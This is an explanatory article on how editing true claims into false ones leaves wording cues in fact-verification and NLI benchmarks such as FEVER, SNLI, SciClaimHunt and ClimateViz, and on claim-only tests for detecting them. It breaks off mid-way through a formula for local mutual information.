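# Shortcut learning from negated claims in fact-verification benchmarks

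## How a model can label a claim without reading the evidence

Fact verification is the task of deciding whether a piece of evidence supports a claim, refutes it, or does neither. The claim is a sentence, and the evidence can be a passage of text, a table or a chart. Researchers test systems on benchmarks, which are collections of claims with evidence and correct labels, and score each system by how often it gives the correct label. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) built one widely used benchmark, FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification), from 185,445 claims and the opening sections of Wikipedia articles.

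A typical FEVER claim is "The Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA." One Wikipedia sentence places the riots in Los Angeles County, and another describes that county as the most populous in the country, so the claim is labeled *supported*. A claim that the evidence contradicts is labeled *refuted*. All other claims are labeled *not enough information*, including some that the evidence seems to contradict. For example, Thorne and colleagues told annotators to choose this label for "Shakira is Canadian" when the evidence was a sentence describing her as a Colombian singer, because a person can hold two citizenships. The label describes how the evidence bears on the claim, not whether the claim is true. Some benchmarks use only *supported* and *refuted*.

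Fact verification closely resembles natural language inference (NLI), in which a system decides whether one sentence, the premise, entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another, the hypothesis. In fact verification, the evidence is the premise and the claim is the hypothesis. The main difference is that an NLI data set supplies the premise, usually a single sentence, while a FEVER system must first find its evidence in Wikipedia. The remaining step is NLI, and Thorne and colleagues used an existing NLI model for it. So when NLI researchers find a fault in how they make their data, builders of fact-verification benchmarks have reason to look for the same fault in theirs.

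### Why builders make false claims out of true ones

If every claim in a benchmark were true, a system could score perfectly by always answering "supported". Benchmark builders therefore need false claims, each with evidence that refutes it, and these are hard to collect.

In *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022) took 100 misinformation claims from the fact-checking sites PolitiFact and Snopes. They excluded 25 that did not suit a text-only task and analyzed how the fact-checkers had refuted the other 75. The fact-checkers had found evidence that directly contradicted the claim in only 20 cases. More often, they had traced the claim to its source and shown that the source was unreliable or did not support it. For example, they refuted the claim that producing COVID-19 vaccines might kill 500,000 sharks by showing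 that it relied on a false assumption about an ingredient. Nobody had published a document stating that vaccine production would not kill sharks.

The same scarcity shows up in the data sets. Of the 16 that Glockner and colleagues surveyed, ten contained real-world misinformation. In all ten, the evidence was insufficient to settle the claim, or it had leaked from articles published after fact-checkers gave their verdict, or both. The other six avoided these problems by getting their false claims in other ways, such as deriving them from true ones.

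In *Fact or Fiction*, Wadden, Lin and colleagues (2020) built SciFact, a data set of scientific claims, from sentences in which one research article cites another. The cited article supports the sentence unless the citing author has made a mistake, so this method yields almost only true claims. To get refuted ones, the team had an expert write negations of existing claims.

Editing a true claim also saves a benchmark's builders from having to search for new evidence. If they change a true claim so that it contradicts the original, the sentence that supported the original refutes the new claim. A *flipped claim* is a false claim made this way, whether by negation, an opposite word, a swapped name or a changed number. FEVER's builders had a separate round of labelling, but their annotators also started from Wikipedia sentences and altered the claims they had drawn from them, so refuting evidence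 was usually easy to find.

The practice continues. *SciClaimHunt* (2025) used the language model Llama to negate true scientific claims, prompting it for "strong negations that are surely false", and created more refuted items by changing numbers or pairing a claim with the wrong paper. *Overview of the NTCIR-19 SciClaimEval Task* (Ho, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) still describes editing the claim as the usual way to create refuted examples, and warns that it can leave surface cues for models to exploit.

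### A verdict from the wording alone

FEVER contains the claim that Stanley Williams "stayed in Cuba his whole life". The correct label is *refuted*, because the evidence sentence places Williams in the West Side Crips, a street gang with roots in South Central Los Angeles. A reader who has never heard of Williams may well guess from the claim alone that it is false. People seldom record that somebody stayed in one place, and the claim reads like the reversal of a sentence about a man who moved.

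A reader can guess the right label from a claim's tone without using the evidence. Schuster and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, pair one such claim with an invented sentence saying that Stanley was born in Havana and never left the country. The claim's wording is unchanged, but the new evidence supports it, so a reader who judges it by tone gets the label wrong.

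A *cue* is a feature of the wording that predicts the label without the evidence, such as the word "never" in a data set where most claims containing it are false. An *artifact* is a cue that comes from how the data set was built. A *shortcut* is a rule that scores well on a benchmark without doing the task the benchmark is meant to test, such as "answer *refuted* whenever the claim contains a negation". To find out whether such a rule could work, researchers train a *claim-only model*, a classifier that learns from claims and labels and never sees the evidence. It cannot do the task, so any score above the majority baseline (the score for always giving the most common label) must come from the claim itself. On FEVER, claim-only models scored close to the best systems that read the evidence.

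NLI researchers had already found this problem in 2018, using "hypothesis-only" models. To build the Stanford Natural Language Inference data set (SNLI), crowd workers read image captions and wrote three sentences about each: one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on those sentences without the captions. It labelled 67.0% of the test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a successor that draws on fiction, letters, telephone speech and other genres, the classifier scored 53.9% and 52.3% on the two test sets, against baselines of about 35%.

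Negation was one of the main cues for contradiction. One worker who was asked to contradict a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks wrote that the woman "is not taking money for any of her sticks". Gururangan and colleagues found that "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were strong indicators of contradiction. But no single word explains the result. In MultiNLI, even the most common of the five words that best predicted contradiction appeared in fewer than 8% of the contradictions. The classifier was combining many weak cues, so removing any one word from the data set would have helped little.

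Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten NLI data sets and beat the majority baseline on six. Their accuracy on SNLI was 69.0%. They also listed the words most strongly associated with one label. "Nobody" occurred 52 times in the SNLI hypotheses they counted, every time in a contradiction. "Sleeping" is a cue too, although it contains no negation. It occurred 108 times, 88% of them in contradictions. The captions mostly describe people doing things, and the quickest way to contradict such a caption is to say that the person is sleeping.

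More recent papers support these findings. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers also do well on NLI data written by language models, so replacing crowd workers with language models does not remove the problem. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports that the top features for contradiction in SNLI are still "not", "nobody", "no" and "never".

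### Answering from knowledge of the world

A model can also label a claim without the evidence because it already knows the answer. One of the data sets that Poliak and colleagues tested asks, among other things, whether the subject of a sentence was sentient. Their hypothesis-only model correctly accepted that experts were sentient and rejected the same statement about a campaign. It had learned something about experts and campaigns, rather than just an association between a word like "nobody" and the contradiction label. They considered such background knowledge arguably a legitimate part of understanding language, but thought relying on it went against the spirit of a task that is supposed to depend on both sentences.

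Large language models can label many more claims this way, using what they learned in training. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a separate task. Given "The Eiffel Tower is located in Paris" and no documents, a system has to estimate from the model's internal signals how likely the claim is to be true. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) gave Llama 3.1 claims to fact-check without evidence. The model labeled nearly half of them "Not Enough Evidence" and reached a verdict on the others.

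Wording cues work only as long as new claims follow the same wording patterns as the training claims. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, demonstrated this on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions about common misconceptions in which each question has one true and one false answer. They trained a small classifier on six surface features of the answers, mainly to do with negation, hedging and length, and it told true answers from false ones 68.9% of the time without seeing the questions. They then had a language model write 131 new pairs on the same topics with the surface features reversed, and the classifier got every pair wrong. The new pairs were designed to make it fail, so this result doesn't estimate its ordinary performance, but a classifier that relied on factual knowledge would have labelled them correctly.

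A model that relies on stored world knowledge can mislabel a claim when the facts change. Schuster and colleagues give the example "Halep failed to ever win a Wimbledon title", about the tennis player Simona Halep, which was true until she won in July 2019. A model that relies on facts stored in 2018 labels the claim *supported* even after her win. A model that treats "failed to" as a sign of falsehood labels it *refuted* even before her win. A model has to read the current evidence to label the claim correctly both before and after the win.

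When a model correctly labels a claim false, it can be hard to tell whether it knew the fact or only responded to the phrasing. *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026) therefore tests for stored knowledge on true claims only. The model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, had to judge each claim true and, in a separate test, supply the exact figure when it was masked. It did both for 0.4% of the claims. This suggests that stored knowledge explains very little of a model's score on claims drawn from large statistical tables, but the finding does not extend to claims about famous people and places.

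### From a cue in the data to a misleading score

A high claim-only score raises three questions, each of which needs its own test: whether the data contain a cue, whether a model that has the evidence still uses the cue, and whether the model's score is therefore misleading. The claim-only score alone is not enough to conclude that a benchmark is broken and its leaderboard worthless.

A claim-only model tests only whether the claims in a dataset carry information about their labels. A high score shows that they do, but a low score is weaker evidence that they don't, because a different classifier might find cues that this one missed.

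A claim-only model's accuracy doesn't show whether a model that also gets the evidence will use it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this. They picked SNLI items likely to contain cues and rewrote the premises by hand so that the correct label changed, leaving the hypotheses alone. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would have kept giving the old label and scored close to zero. RoBERTa, a language model they had trained on the ordinary SNLI data, scored between 76% and 90% on five of the six kinds of label change. The exception was hypotheses that went from neutral to entailed, where it scored 42%. This suggests that the model used the premise most of the time, despite the cues in its training data, but by no means always.

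Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, reached a less comforting result with a broader test. Whenever a model predicted entailment or contradiction, they replaced the premise with a random one from another item, which should turn the answer to neutral, and counted how often the prediction changed. For models trained on MultiNLI it changed only 47% to 82% of the time. On SQuAD2.0, a reading-comprehension data set that also contains strong cues, it changed more than 97% of the time. Cues of similar or greater strength led to reliance in one data set and hardly any in the other, so a builder can't infer reliance from the claim-only score and has to measure it. (Their test has a gap of its own: a model that merely checks whether the two texts share words will pass it.)

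Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into items their hypothesis-only classifier had labeled correctly and items it had labeled incorrectly. The strongest of the three full NLI models they tried scored 86.5% overall, 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. They concluded that the overall score overstated the model's ability. But the 72.7% isn't a clean measure of that ability either, because items that defeat one classifier may simply be harder. The split also takes the contradictions that contain "no" out of the second group. In the items that remain, "no" mostly accompanies the other labels, so a model that relies on the cue even slightly loses points.

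A more modest correction is to report the hypothesis-only result as the baseline, as Poliak and colleagues recommended. The best published SNLI score at the time was 89.3%, which is 55 points above always guessing the most common label but only about 20 points above a model given only the hypothesis. Those 20 points are reasonable evidence that the system was using the premise, but it could have scored the rest with or without it.

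## Ways to flip a claim and the trace each one leaves

Benchmark builders can make a true claim false in many ways. To compare them, the table applies seven edits to the claim "Mean winter temperature in Wales rose between 1890 and 2020", which has a chart of Welsh winter temperatures as its evidence. In the last row, the claim stays the same and the evidence changes. The claim is shortened from an example in *CLIMATEVIZ* (Su, Si and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of claims about climate charts.

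| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Insert "not" | Mean winter temperature in Wales did not rise between 1890 and 2020. |
| Negative verb | Mean winter temperature in Wales failed to rise between 1890 and 2020. |
| Exclusive word | Mean winter temperature rose only in Wales between 1890 and 2020. |
| Opposite word | Mean winter temperature in Wales fell between 1890 and 2020. |
| Swapped entity | Mean winter temperature in Scotland rose between 1890 and 2020. |
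| Changed number | Mean winter temperature in Wales rose between 1950 and 2020. |
| Free rewrite | Welsh winters have grown dramatically colder since 1890, with no sign of recovery in recent decades. |
| Wrong document | The original claim, with a chart of rainfall in Northern Ireland. |

### "Not", "failed to" and "only"

A program can easily insert "not" into a claim. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (Anschütz, Lozano and Groh, 2023) describes one that finds a sentence's main verb and negates it, or deletes the negation if the sentence already has one. The trace is the negation word. If the source was true, the result is nearly always false, but a program that changes only the verb can produce exceptions. It would turn "Some patients improved" into "Some patients did not improve", and both can be true of the same trial.

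A negative verb such as "failed to" avoids "not" but leaves a trace at least as strong. *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* reports that 83% of the uses of "did not" in FEVER's training claims occur in refuted claims, compared with 88% for "failed to" and between 87% and 90% for "refused to", "unable to" and "yet to". The risk of a wrong label is about the same as with "not". "Failed to" also implies that somebody tried or expected something, so it sounds odd when the subject is a temperature.

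Adding "only" to a claim rules out every other case without using a negation word. In FEVER, 86% of uses of "only ever" are in refuted claims, and *FaVIQ* (2021) lists "is only" among the phrases most typical of refuted claims. The bigger problem is that the "refuted" label may be wrong. The Welsh chart can't refute the claim that temperature rose only in Wales, because it has no data on anywhere else. The correct label is *not enough information* unless the builder adds evidence of warming somewhere else.

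### Opposites, names and numbers

"Fell" appears in plenty of true sentences, but the flipped claim is recognizable because it's implausible. Anyone who has heard of global warming will doubt that Welsh winters have cooled since 1890. Even without that knowledge, a classifier can learn from the labels that "temperature" with "fell" means *refuted* if most of the true temperature trends in a benchmark go up. The label is correct as long as the original word and its replacement exclude each other. Words of degree are riskier because their meanings can overlap. One edit in ClimateViz changes a "slight" upward shift in sunshine to a "significant" one, and two careful readers of the same chart could disagree about which it is.

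Swapping an entity adds no negation and often leaves the claim sounding natural, though a model may still notice a name that doesn't fit the rest of the sentence. In *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025), a claim-only model trained on automatically generated claims, with entity swaps for the false ones, scored close to chance on SciFact, though a difference in domain may explain part of that. Swapped claims can also be wrongly labeled as refuted. If a claim that Welsh winters warmed is changed to be about Scottish winters, it is probably still true, and a chart of Welsh winters can't refute it. A swap produces a refuted claim only if the evidence rules out the new name, as when it names the only winner of a race.

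Changing a number has the same weakness. Moving the start date from 1890 to 1950 produces a claim that the same chart may well support. The edit works better on a number that is central to the claim, such as the size of a rise, but then the builder has to choose how much to change it. A small change may be hidden by rounding or by the thickness of a line on the chart, while a large one can produce a value that no reader would believe.

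### Free rewrites and wrong documents

A language model that writes a false sentence in its own words can leave several traces at once. The rewrite in the table is longer than its source, uses the strong word "dramatically" and adds an unrequested detail about recent decades.

Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, measured how well such habits predict the label. They gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral the instructions that SNLI's crowd workers had received, then trained hypothesis-only classifiers on the output. The classifiers reached 86% to 96% accuracy, compared with 72% on the human-written sentences. Each model reused certain phrases to contradict captions. GPT-4 wrote "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in a training set of about 134,000 items. A simple classifier using only ten words passed 60% on every machine-written set but barely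 beat the majority baseline on SNLI. The models were inventing contradictions rather than editing true sentences, so these figures describe the least constrained form of rewriting.

Length can also become a cue if people write the supported claims and a model writes the refuted ones. The three models' sentences averaged 9.1 to 9.4 tokens (roughly, words), while the crowd workers' averaged 8.1. This gap is harmless if one writer produces all the claims. The labels also need checking. In hand-checked samples of 100 contradictions per model, Proebsting and Poliak agreed with all of GPT-4's labels but only 90% of Mistral's.

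Anschütz and her co-authors found extra changes in a collection of refuted claims made from Wikipedia sentences, so they discarded every pair in which the two versions shared too few words or differed in length by four or more words. A benchmark builder could apply the same limits to a language model's rewrites.

Pairing a true claim with the wrong document leaves no trace in the claim, provided that the same claim also appears with its right document. A claim-only model then gets the same sentence with two different labels and can't learn a shortcut from it. However, a model that also reads the document can classify the pair by checking whether the two are about the same topic, without checking whether the document supports the claim. The "refuted" label is also usually wrong, since a chart of rainfall in Northern Ireland, for example, doesn't refute a claim about Welsh winters.

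### Why one-sided editing makes the cue

None of these words inherently signals falsehood, since negating a false claim produces a true one. The data set in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) includes the false sentence "The Spanish word 'dos' means 'enemy'" and its true negation, along with negated versions of true sentences. *This is not a Dataset* (2023) contains 381,300 sentences built from affirmative and negative templates, and both kinds of template produce true and false sentences.

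The word "not" becomes a cue for the *refuted* label when dataset builders negate only true claims and label all the results *refuted*. They rarely include enough true claims that contain negation to offset this, although negation is common in ordinary English. *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora* (2022) puts the rate of negation at 22.6% to 29.9% in general English, and at 0.8% to 16% in all but one of the data sets it covers.

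Suppose a benchmark has 500 supported claims and 500 refuted ones, and that 15 of the supported claims and 150 of the refuted ones contain a negation. Of the 165 negated claims, 91% are refuted. A rule that labels every negated claim *refuted* and every other claim *supported* would correctly label the 150 negated refuted claims and the 485 supported claims without a negation. Its accuracy would be 63.5% without using any evidence.

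In general, let *N* be the number of claims and *S* the number of supported ones. Let *a* be the number of refuted claims with a negation and *b* the number of supported claims with one. Then:

- the share of negated claims that are refuted is *a* / (*a* + *b*);
- the rule's accuracy is (*a* + *S* − *b*) / *N*, which equals 1/2 + (*a* − *b*) / *N* when half the claims are supported.

The next table keeps the 150 negated refuted claims and the equal split, and varies only *b*.

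| Supported claims with a negation (*b*) | Negated claims that are refuted | Accuracy of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 65.0% |
| 15 | 91% | 63.5% |
| 75 | 67% | 57.5% |
| 150 | 50% | 50.0% |

In the first row, every claim containing "not" is refuted, but the rule scores only 65% because it misclassifies the 350 refuted claims that contain no negation. A list of give-away words with their percentages therefore means little unless it also reports how common each word is. In the last row, negation no longer predicts the label, even though the benchmark now contains 300 negated claims instead of 165.

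*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) describes the same imbalance as a process of rejection. A dataset builder draws items from a balanced pool and, with probability *r*, discards any item that has both a certain word and a certain label. Among the remaining items that contain the word, the share with the other label is 1 / (2 − *r*). A share of 150/165 corresponds to *r* = 0.9, as if the builder had started with 150 negated claims under each label and discarded nine out of ten of the supported ones.

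Collecting more data in the same way doesn't help, because *r* stays the same. It even makes slight biases easier to detect. If a word goes with *refuted* 55% of the time, that rate is one standard error from an even split after 100 occurrences, which could easily be chance, but ten standard errors away after 10,000. When Gardner and colleagues tested every word in SNLI, they found reliable biases even in words as ordinary as "for" and "to".

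They hold that no single word should predict the label in a test of language understanding. Real text doesn't meet this strict standard, and they accept that "amazing" predicts a positive film review and that a system for sorting reviews should use it. False claims outside benchmarks may have typical wording too, but a benchmark meant to measure whether a system uses evidence shouldn't give credit for recognizing that wording.

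In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) tested whether balancing a word removes the advantage it gives a model. They used a related task, in which a model reads an argument and picks which of two assumptions makes it work. One argument goes from the premise "People can choose not to use Google" to the conclusion "Google is not a harmful monopoly". The right assumption is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. In 64% of the items, "not" appeared in only one of the two assumptions, and choosing that one was right 61% of the time. BERT, a language model from 2018, scored 77% in its best run, and 71% when it saw the assumptions without the argument.

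Niven and Kao then added a copy of each item with the conclusion negated, which made the other assumption the right one. "Not" remained as common in the assumptions, but now appeared equally often in right and wrong ones. Trained on the original items and tested on the new set, BERT scored 53% at best and 50% on average.

Balancing single words does not remove every shortcut, as the Welsh claim shows. Suppose the benchmark includes four versions of it: "rose" and "did not fall", which are true, and "fell" and "did not rise", which are false. Each verb appears once in a true claim and once in a false one, and so does "not". No single word predicts the label, but the combination of verb and negation predicts it perfectly once a model has learned that temperatures in this benchmark go up. Niven and Kao found something similar when they also trained on balanced data. Their model beat chance by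 using patterns that ran across conclusion and assumption. As long as the evidence behind a claim never changes, some combination of words in the claim can still predict the label.

### Why a flip without "not" can still leak

True claims follow patterns common in their field. Researchers mostly publish methods that beat older ones and treatments that have some effect, so a claim that a new method is slower and less accurate than its rivals looks like a flip. The edit can also make the sentence incoherent, because the surrounding words still fit the old meaning. In one ClimateViz example, the builders replaced "sunshine duration" with "maximum temperature" and changed nothing else, so the new claim gives England's average maximum temperature in August 2021 as "approximately 186.6 hours".

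Careful editing avoids that sort of accident but may not hide which version is the original. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) built BrainBench, a test described in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, from 200 recent abstracts in the *Journal of Neuroscience*. Editors made a second version of each abstract with a different result, taking care to keep it coherent. A typical edit turns "decreases" into "increases", according to *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge* (2024), which uses the same test.

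Luo and colleagues measured each version's perplexity, or how surprising the text is to a language model, and counted the less surprising version as the model's choice. The models picked the original 81.4% of the time on average. Neuroscientists picked it 63.4% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The team looked for signs that the models had memorized the abstracts and found none.

They fairly describe this as an ability to predict results. In a fact-verification benchmark, the same ability would let a model label claims without reading the evidence, but 81.4% is probably too high an estimate of its accuracy on ordinary claims. The models could compare two versions of the same text, while a fact-verification system usually gets one claim at a time. The models also did much worse when they saw only the altered sentences from the abstract. A short claim gives a model less information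 than an abstract does, especially if it leaves out the method and setting.

### Three recipes from 2025

Besides the negations, changed numbers and wrong papers mentioned earlier, *SciClaimHunt* replaces named entities. Its request for "surely false" negations invites implausible claims. One published example says that AdaBERT, a method for compressing BERT, "achieves inferior performance while significantly worsening the efficiency", making the model at least 12 times slower and 11 times larger. Nobody would publish such a method, so a reader can reject the claim at once. The evidence printed beside it doesn't mention AdaBERT.

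Other examples have doubtful labels. One claim, about how well a model's output agrees with human judgment, is labeled *refuted*, but its evidence comes from a paper on document structure. Another claim, that removing "unnatural language" from documents harms clustering, is labeled *supported*, although its evidence reports that clustering improved. Four annotators rated 100 claims for fluency, faithfulness to the source, and whether each claim was self-contained and made a single point, but none of these ratings would reveal a cue.

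A BERT classifier that received retrieved passages scored 98.5% on SciClaimHunt. The same kind of model scored 72.8% when trained on SciClaimHunt and tested on SciFact, where always answering "supported" would score 64%. Cues that don't carry over to SciFact could explain the drop, but so could the change from computer science to biomedicine and from long passages to one or two sentences. Another of the team's models fell much less, from 92.1% to 82.3%. *SciClaimHunt* doesn't report a claim-only test, which would show how much of the 98.5% a model could reach without evidence.

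ClimateViz has stricter checks. Volunteers wrote true claims about the charts, and GPT-4o then made refuted versions in three ways: reversing a trend, exaggerating a change or swapping one measurement for another. Su and colleagues kept only the new claims that an NLI model scored above 0.8 for contradiction with the original, which left 20,148 of 23,190. Two experts then checked that each remaining claim was well formed and that its chart clearly refuted it. The finished data set has 19,504 refuted claims.

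These steps protect the labels but do little about cues, because neither the filtering nor the expert review required checking whether a reader could reject the claim without the chart. One published example gives a temperature of 186.6 hours, which a reader can reject without seeing the chart. The filter might even strengthen the cues. NLI models learn from data in which negation is associated with contradiction, so this one may have favored the most obvious flips, though nobody has tested that here. By design, the exaggeration edit replaces words like "slight" and "moderate" with words like "severe" and "dramatic" only in refuted claims. Because volunteers wrote the supported claims while GPT-4o edited the refuted ones, any difference in style between them can also serve as a cue.

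Su and colleagues don't report a claim-only test either. They trained Matcha, a chart-reading model, on the benchmark, and it reached only 51.2% when given the chart, compared with 39% for always choosing the most common of the three labels. So the cues weren't enough for this model to score well. But Matcha specializes in images, and a model that is better at processing text might pick up more cues from the claims.

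Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Atomic Reasoning for Scientific Table Claim Verification* that writing false claims from scratch can introduce lexical artifacts. They instead had a language model make the smallest edit that reverses a true claim's meaning, or alter a quantity such as a threshold or a unit. A language model also wrote the true claims, so true and false claims don't come from different kinds of writers, as they do in ClimateViz. People checked the results.

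Even a small edit can bring a second change with it. The example in their prompt concerns a plastic that absorbs more water as its silica content rises. In the true claim, non-frozen water increases with silica "and at a higher rate" than freezable water. The flipped version reads "but at a slower rate". If many flips turn "and" into "but", "but" becomes a cue that a claim is false.

The label in this example is also debatable. Between the two silica levels in the table, non-frozen water rises from 2.6 to 7.7 milligrams per gram and freezable water from 1.1 to 5.3. The flipped claim is false in absolute terms, since non-frozen water gains more, but true in proportional terms, since freezable water grows almost fivefold while non-frozen water triples.

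Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 350 worked examples about machine-learning tables. Its accuracy rose from 63% to 81% on claims in that field, and from 63% to 86% on claims about company finances. The gain in finance, a field the model never trained on, suggests that it learned something general about reading tables. It could also have learned a cue left by the editing, because the same kinds of edit produced the refuted claims in every field. Zhang and colleagues don't report a claim-only test, which could tell the two explanations apart.

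## Testing for cues, worked through on FEVER

FEVER is a convenient benchmark for learning to test for cues because its builders published their instructions to annotators and several teams have since looked for cues in the claims. A benchmark builder can train a model on the claims alone, count how often each word appears with each label, or change the evidence and see whether a model's answer changes too.

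### How annotators wrote the claims

Thorne and colleagues took sentences from the introductions of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages. Each annotator received a random sentence and wrote claims from it, each stating a single fact about the page's subject. Annotators could also use the opening sentence of any page linked from that sentence, so that the claims would do more than paraphrase the source.

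They then altered each claim in up to six ways. The guidelines used "Barack Obama toured the UK" as an example:

| Alteration | Result |
|---|---|
| Rephrase | President Obama visited some places in the United Kingdom. |
| Negate | Obama has never been to the UK before. |
| Substitute something similar | Barack Obama visited France. |
| Substitute something dissimilar | Barack Obama attended the White House Correspondents' Dinner. |
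| Make more specific | Barack Obama made a state visit to London. |
| Make more general | Barack Obama visited a country in the EU. |

Of FEVER's six mutation types, only negation is designed to make a true claim false. Rephrasing a true claim or making it more general keeps it true. The other three can leave it true or make it false. For example, someone who toured the UK may also have visited France.

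In trials, most annotators struggled to write negations that did more than add "not". To discourage the habit, Thorne and colleagues gave them more examples, put all six alterations on one screen and highlighted any altered claim that contained "not". But annotators could avoid the highlighting by writing "never", "failed to" or "refused to" instead, and many seem to have done so, judging by FEVER's word counts.

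The training set has 80,035 supported claims, 29,775 refuted ones and 35,639 with not enough information, so 20.5% are refuted. The public development set, where researchers usually run their tests, has 6,666 of each. All claims from the same Wikipedia page are in the same split, so a classifier can't do well on the development set just by memorizing which statements about a particular actor were false in training. Splitting by page doesn't remove shared writing habits, though, because annotators wrote the claims in every split under the same instructions.

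### Training a model on the claims alone

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe the general procedure behind a claim-only test. For fact verification, the steps are:

1. Choose the part of the input to keep, in this case the claim.
2. Remove everything else from both the training and test items.
3. Train a new model on what is left.
4. Measure its accuracy on the reduced test items.

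The third step is easy to skip. If a builder trains a model on claims and evidence together, then hides the evidence at test time, the model gets a kind of input that was not in its training data. It may then fail even if the claims contain many cues.

In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) ran this test on FEVER with two kinds of classifier, BERT and an older sentence model called InferSent. They compared the results with those of two systems that used evidence.

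| Model | Input | Accuracy on three labels |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same label | None | 33.3% |
| Decomposable attention | Claim and retrieved evidence | 52.1% |
| InferSent, random word vectors | Claim | 54.1% |
| InferSent, pretrained word vectors | Claim | 57.3% |
| BERT | Claim | 61.7% |
| NSMN | Claim and retrieved evidence | 69.7% |

BERT scored 28 points above chance without being given any evidence. The development set is balanced, so BERT could not have done this by learning which label is most common.

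The comparison with the evidence-based systems exaggerates the effect of cues, because those systems had to find their own evidence. Thorne and colleagues report that the FEVER builders' original system, which included the decomposable attention model, retrieved complete evidence for only 44% of the claims that needed it. When they gave the same model the right sentences, its accuracy rose to between 81% and 88%, depending on how they chose sentences for the claims without enough information. NSMN, the best system in FEVER's 2018 competition, also worked from sentences it had selected itself, as *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020) points out. The 8-point gap between BERT and NSMN therefore reflects retrieval failures as well as cues in the claims, while BERT's 28-point lead over chance doesn't depend on retrieval.

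The competition's scoring also limits what a claim-only model can gain. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018) describes a rule that gives no credit for a correct "supported" or "refuted" label unless the system also returns a complete set of evidence, so a system that ignored evidence would do badly. But a system could retrieve the right sentences to satisfy the rule and still choose the label from the claim's wording.

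### How much of the score is world knowledge

The two InferSent results help show how much of a claim-only score comes from world knowledge rather than give-away phrases. One version started with GloVe vectors, which represent each word based on the words that appear near it in a large collection of text. The other started with random vectors and learned only from FEVER's training claims.

Pretrained vectors added only 3.2 points. InferSent still scored 20.8 points above chance without them, so most of its success didn't depend on knowledge from outside FEVER. Schuster and colleagues conjecture that world knowledge is not the main reason claim-only models do well.

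This is good evidence about InferSent but weaker evidence about BERT. GloVe vectors capture that "actor" and "film" are related, but they contain few facts about what a particular actor did. The team left BERT out of this comparison because it had trained on Wikipedia, the source of FEVER's claims. BERT scored 4.4 points higher than InferSent with GloVe, which could be because it had stored facts or because it handled wording better. For a builder, the random-vector result is the most useful of the three because it gives a lower bound on how well a model can score using the training claims alone.

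Prompting a large language model with the claims, without training it on the benchmark, cannot replace this test. The model could score well on claims about popular Wikipedia pages by recalling facts from its training, even if the claims' wording contained no cues. Its training data may also include FEVER's claims and labels.

A low score would be just as hard to interpret. A small classifier can learn from FEVER's training set that "did not" usually goes with *refuted*, but a model that has never seen FEVER's labels can't. A well-informed model might also call "Shakira is Canadian" false, though FEVER labels it *not enough information*. An unaided model's score is useful for finding out whether people could answer a benchmark's claims from memory, but it doesn't measure cues.

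### What a claim-only model can't detect

A benchmark can still contain shortcuts when a claim-only model scores at chance, because some shortcuts appear only when a model is given the claim and evidence together. Feng and colleagues built an extreme case from SNLI. They made three copies of each item, gave each copy a different label and replaced its premise with the name of that label. A hypothesis-only model received the same sentence with three different labels, so it couldn't beat chance, while a model that also received the premise could read the answer there.

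A premise-only model would expose that trick, so they designed another. They put one code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis, chosen so that only the combination revealed the label. A model given both could again score perfectly.

They also found a natural example of this in SNLI. Their BERT model scored 70.1% when given only the hypothesis and 74.6% when also given the last noun of the premise, so it solved 15% of the items it had missed before. In one of these, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the added noun was "camera". No person would consider that word enough to tell whether the boy is crying, but the correct label was *contradiction*, probably because children in captions that mention a camera tend to be smiling at it.

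Someone building a fact-verification benchmark can run the same check by giving a classifier the claim and one noun from the evidence. If the classifier scores several points higher than one given only the claim, the benchmark has a shortcut that a claim-only test would miss.

### Counting which words go with which label

A claim-only score doesn't show which words are responsible for it. Ranking words by the share of their uses that occur with one label, the obvious way to find them, puts rare words at the top. A phrase that occurs only once, in a refuted claim, scores 100%.

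Schuster and colleagues used local mutual information (LMI) instead, which also takes frequency into account. For a bigram *w* (a sequence of two words) and a label *l*, the formula is:

LMI(*w*, *l*) = *p*(*w*, *l*) × log( *p*(*l* | *w*) / *p*(*l*) )

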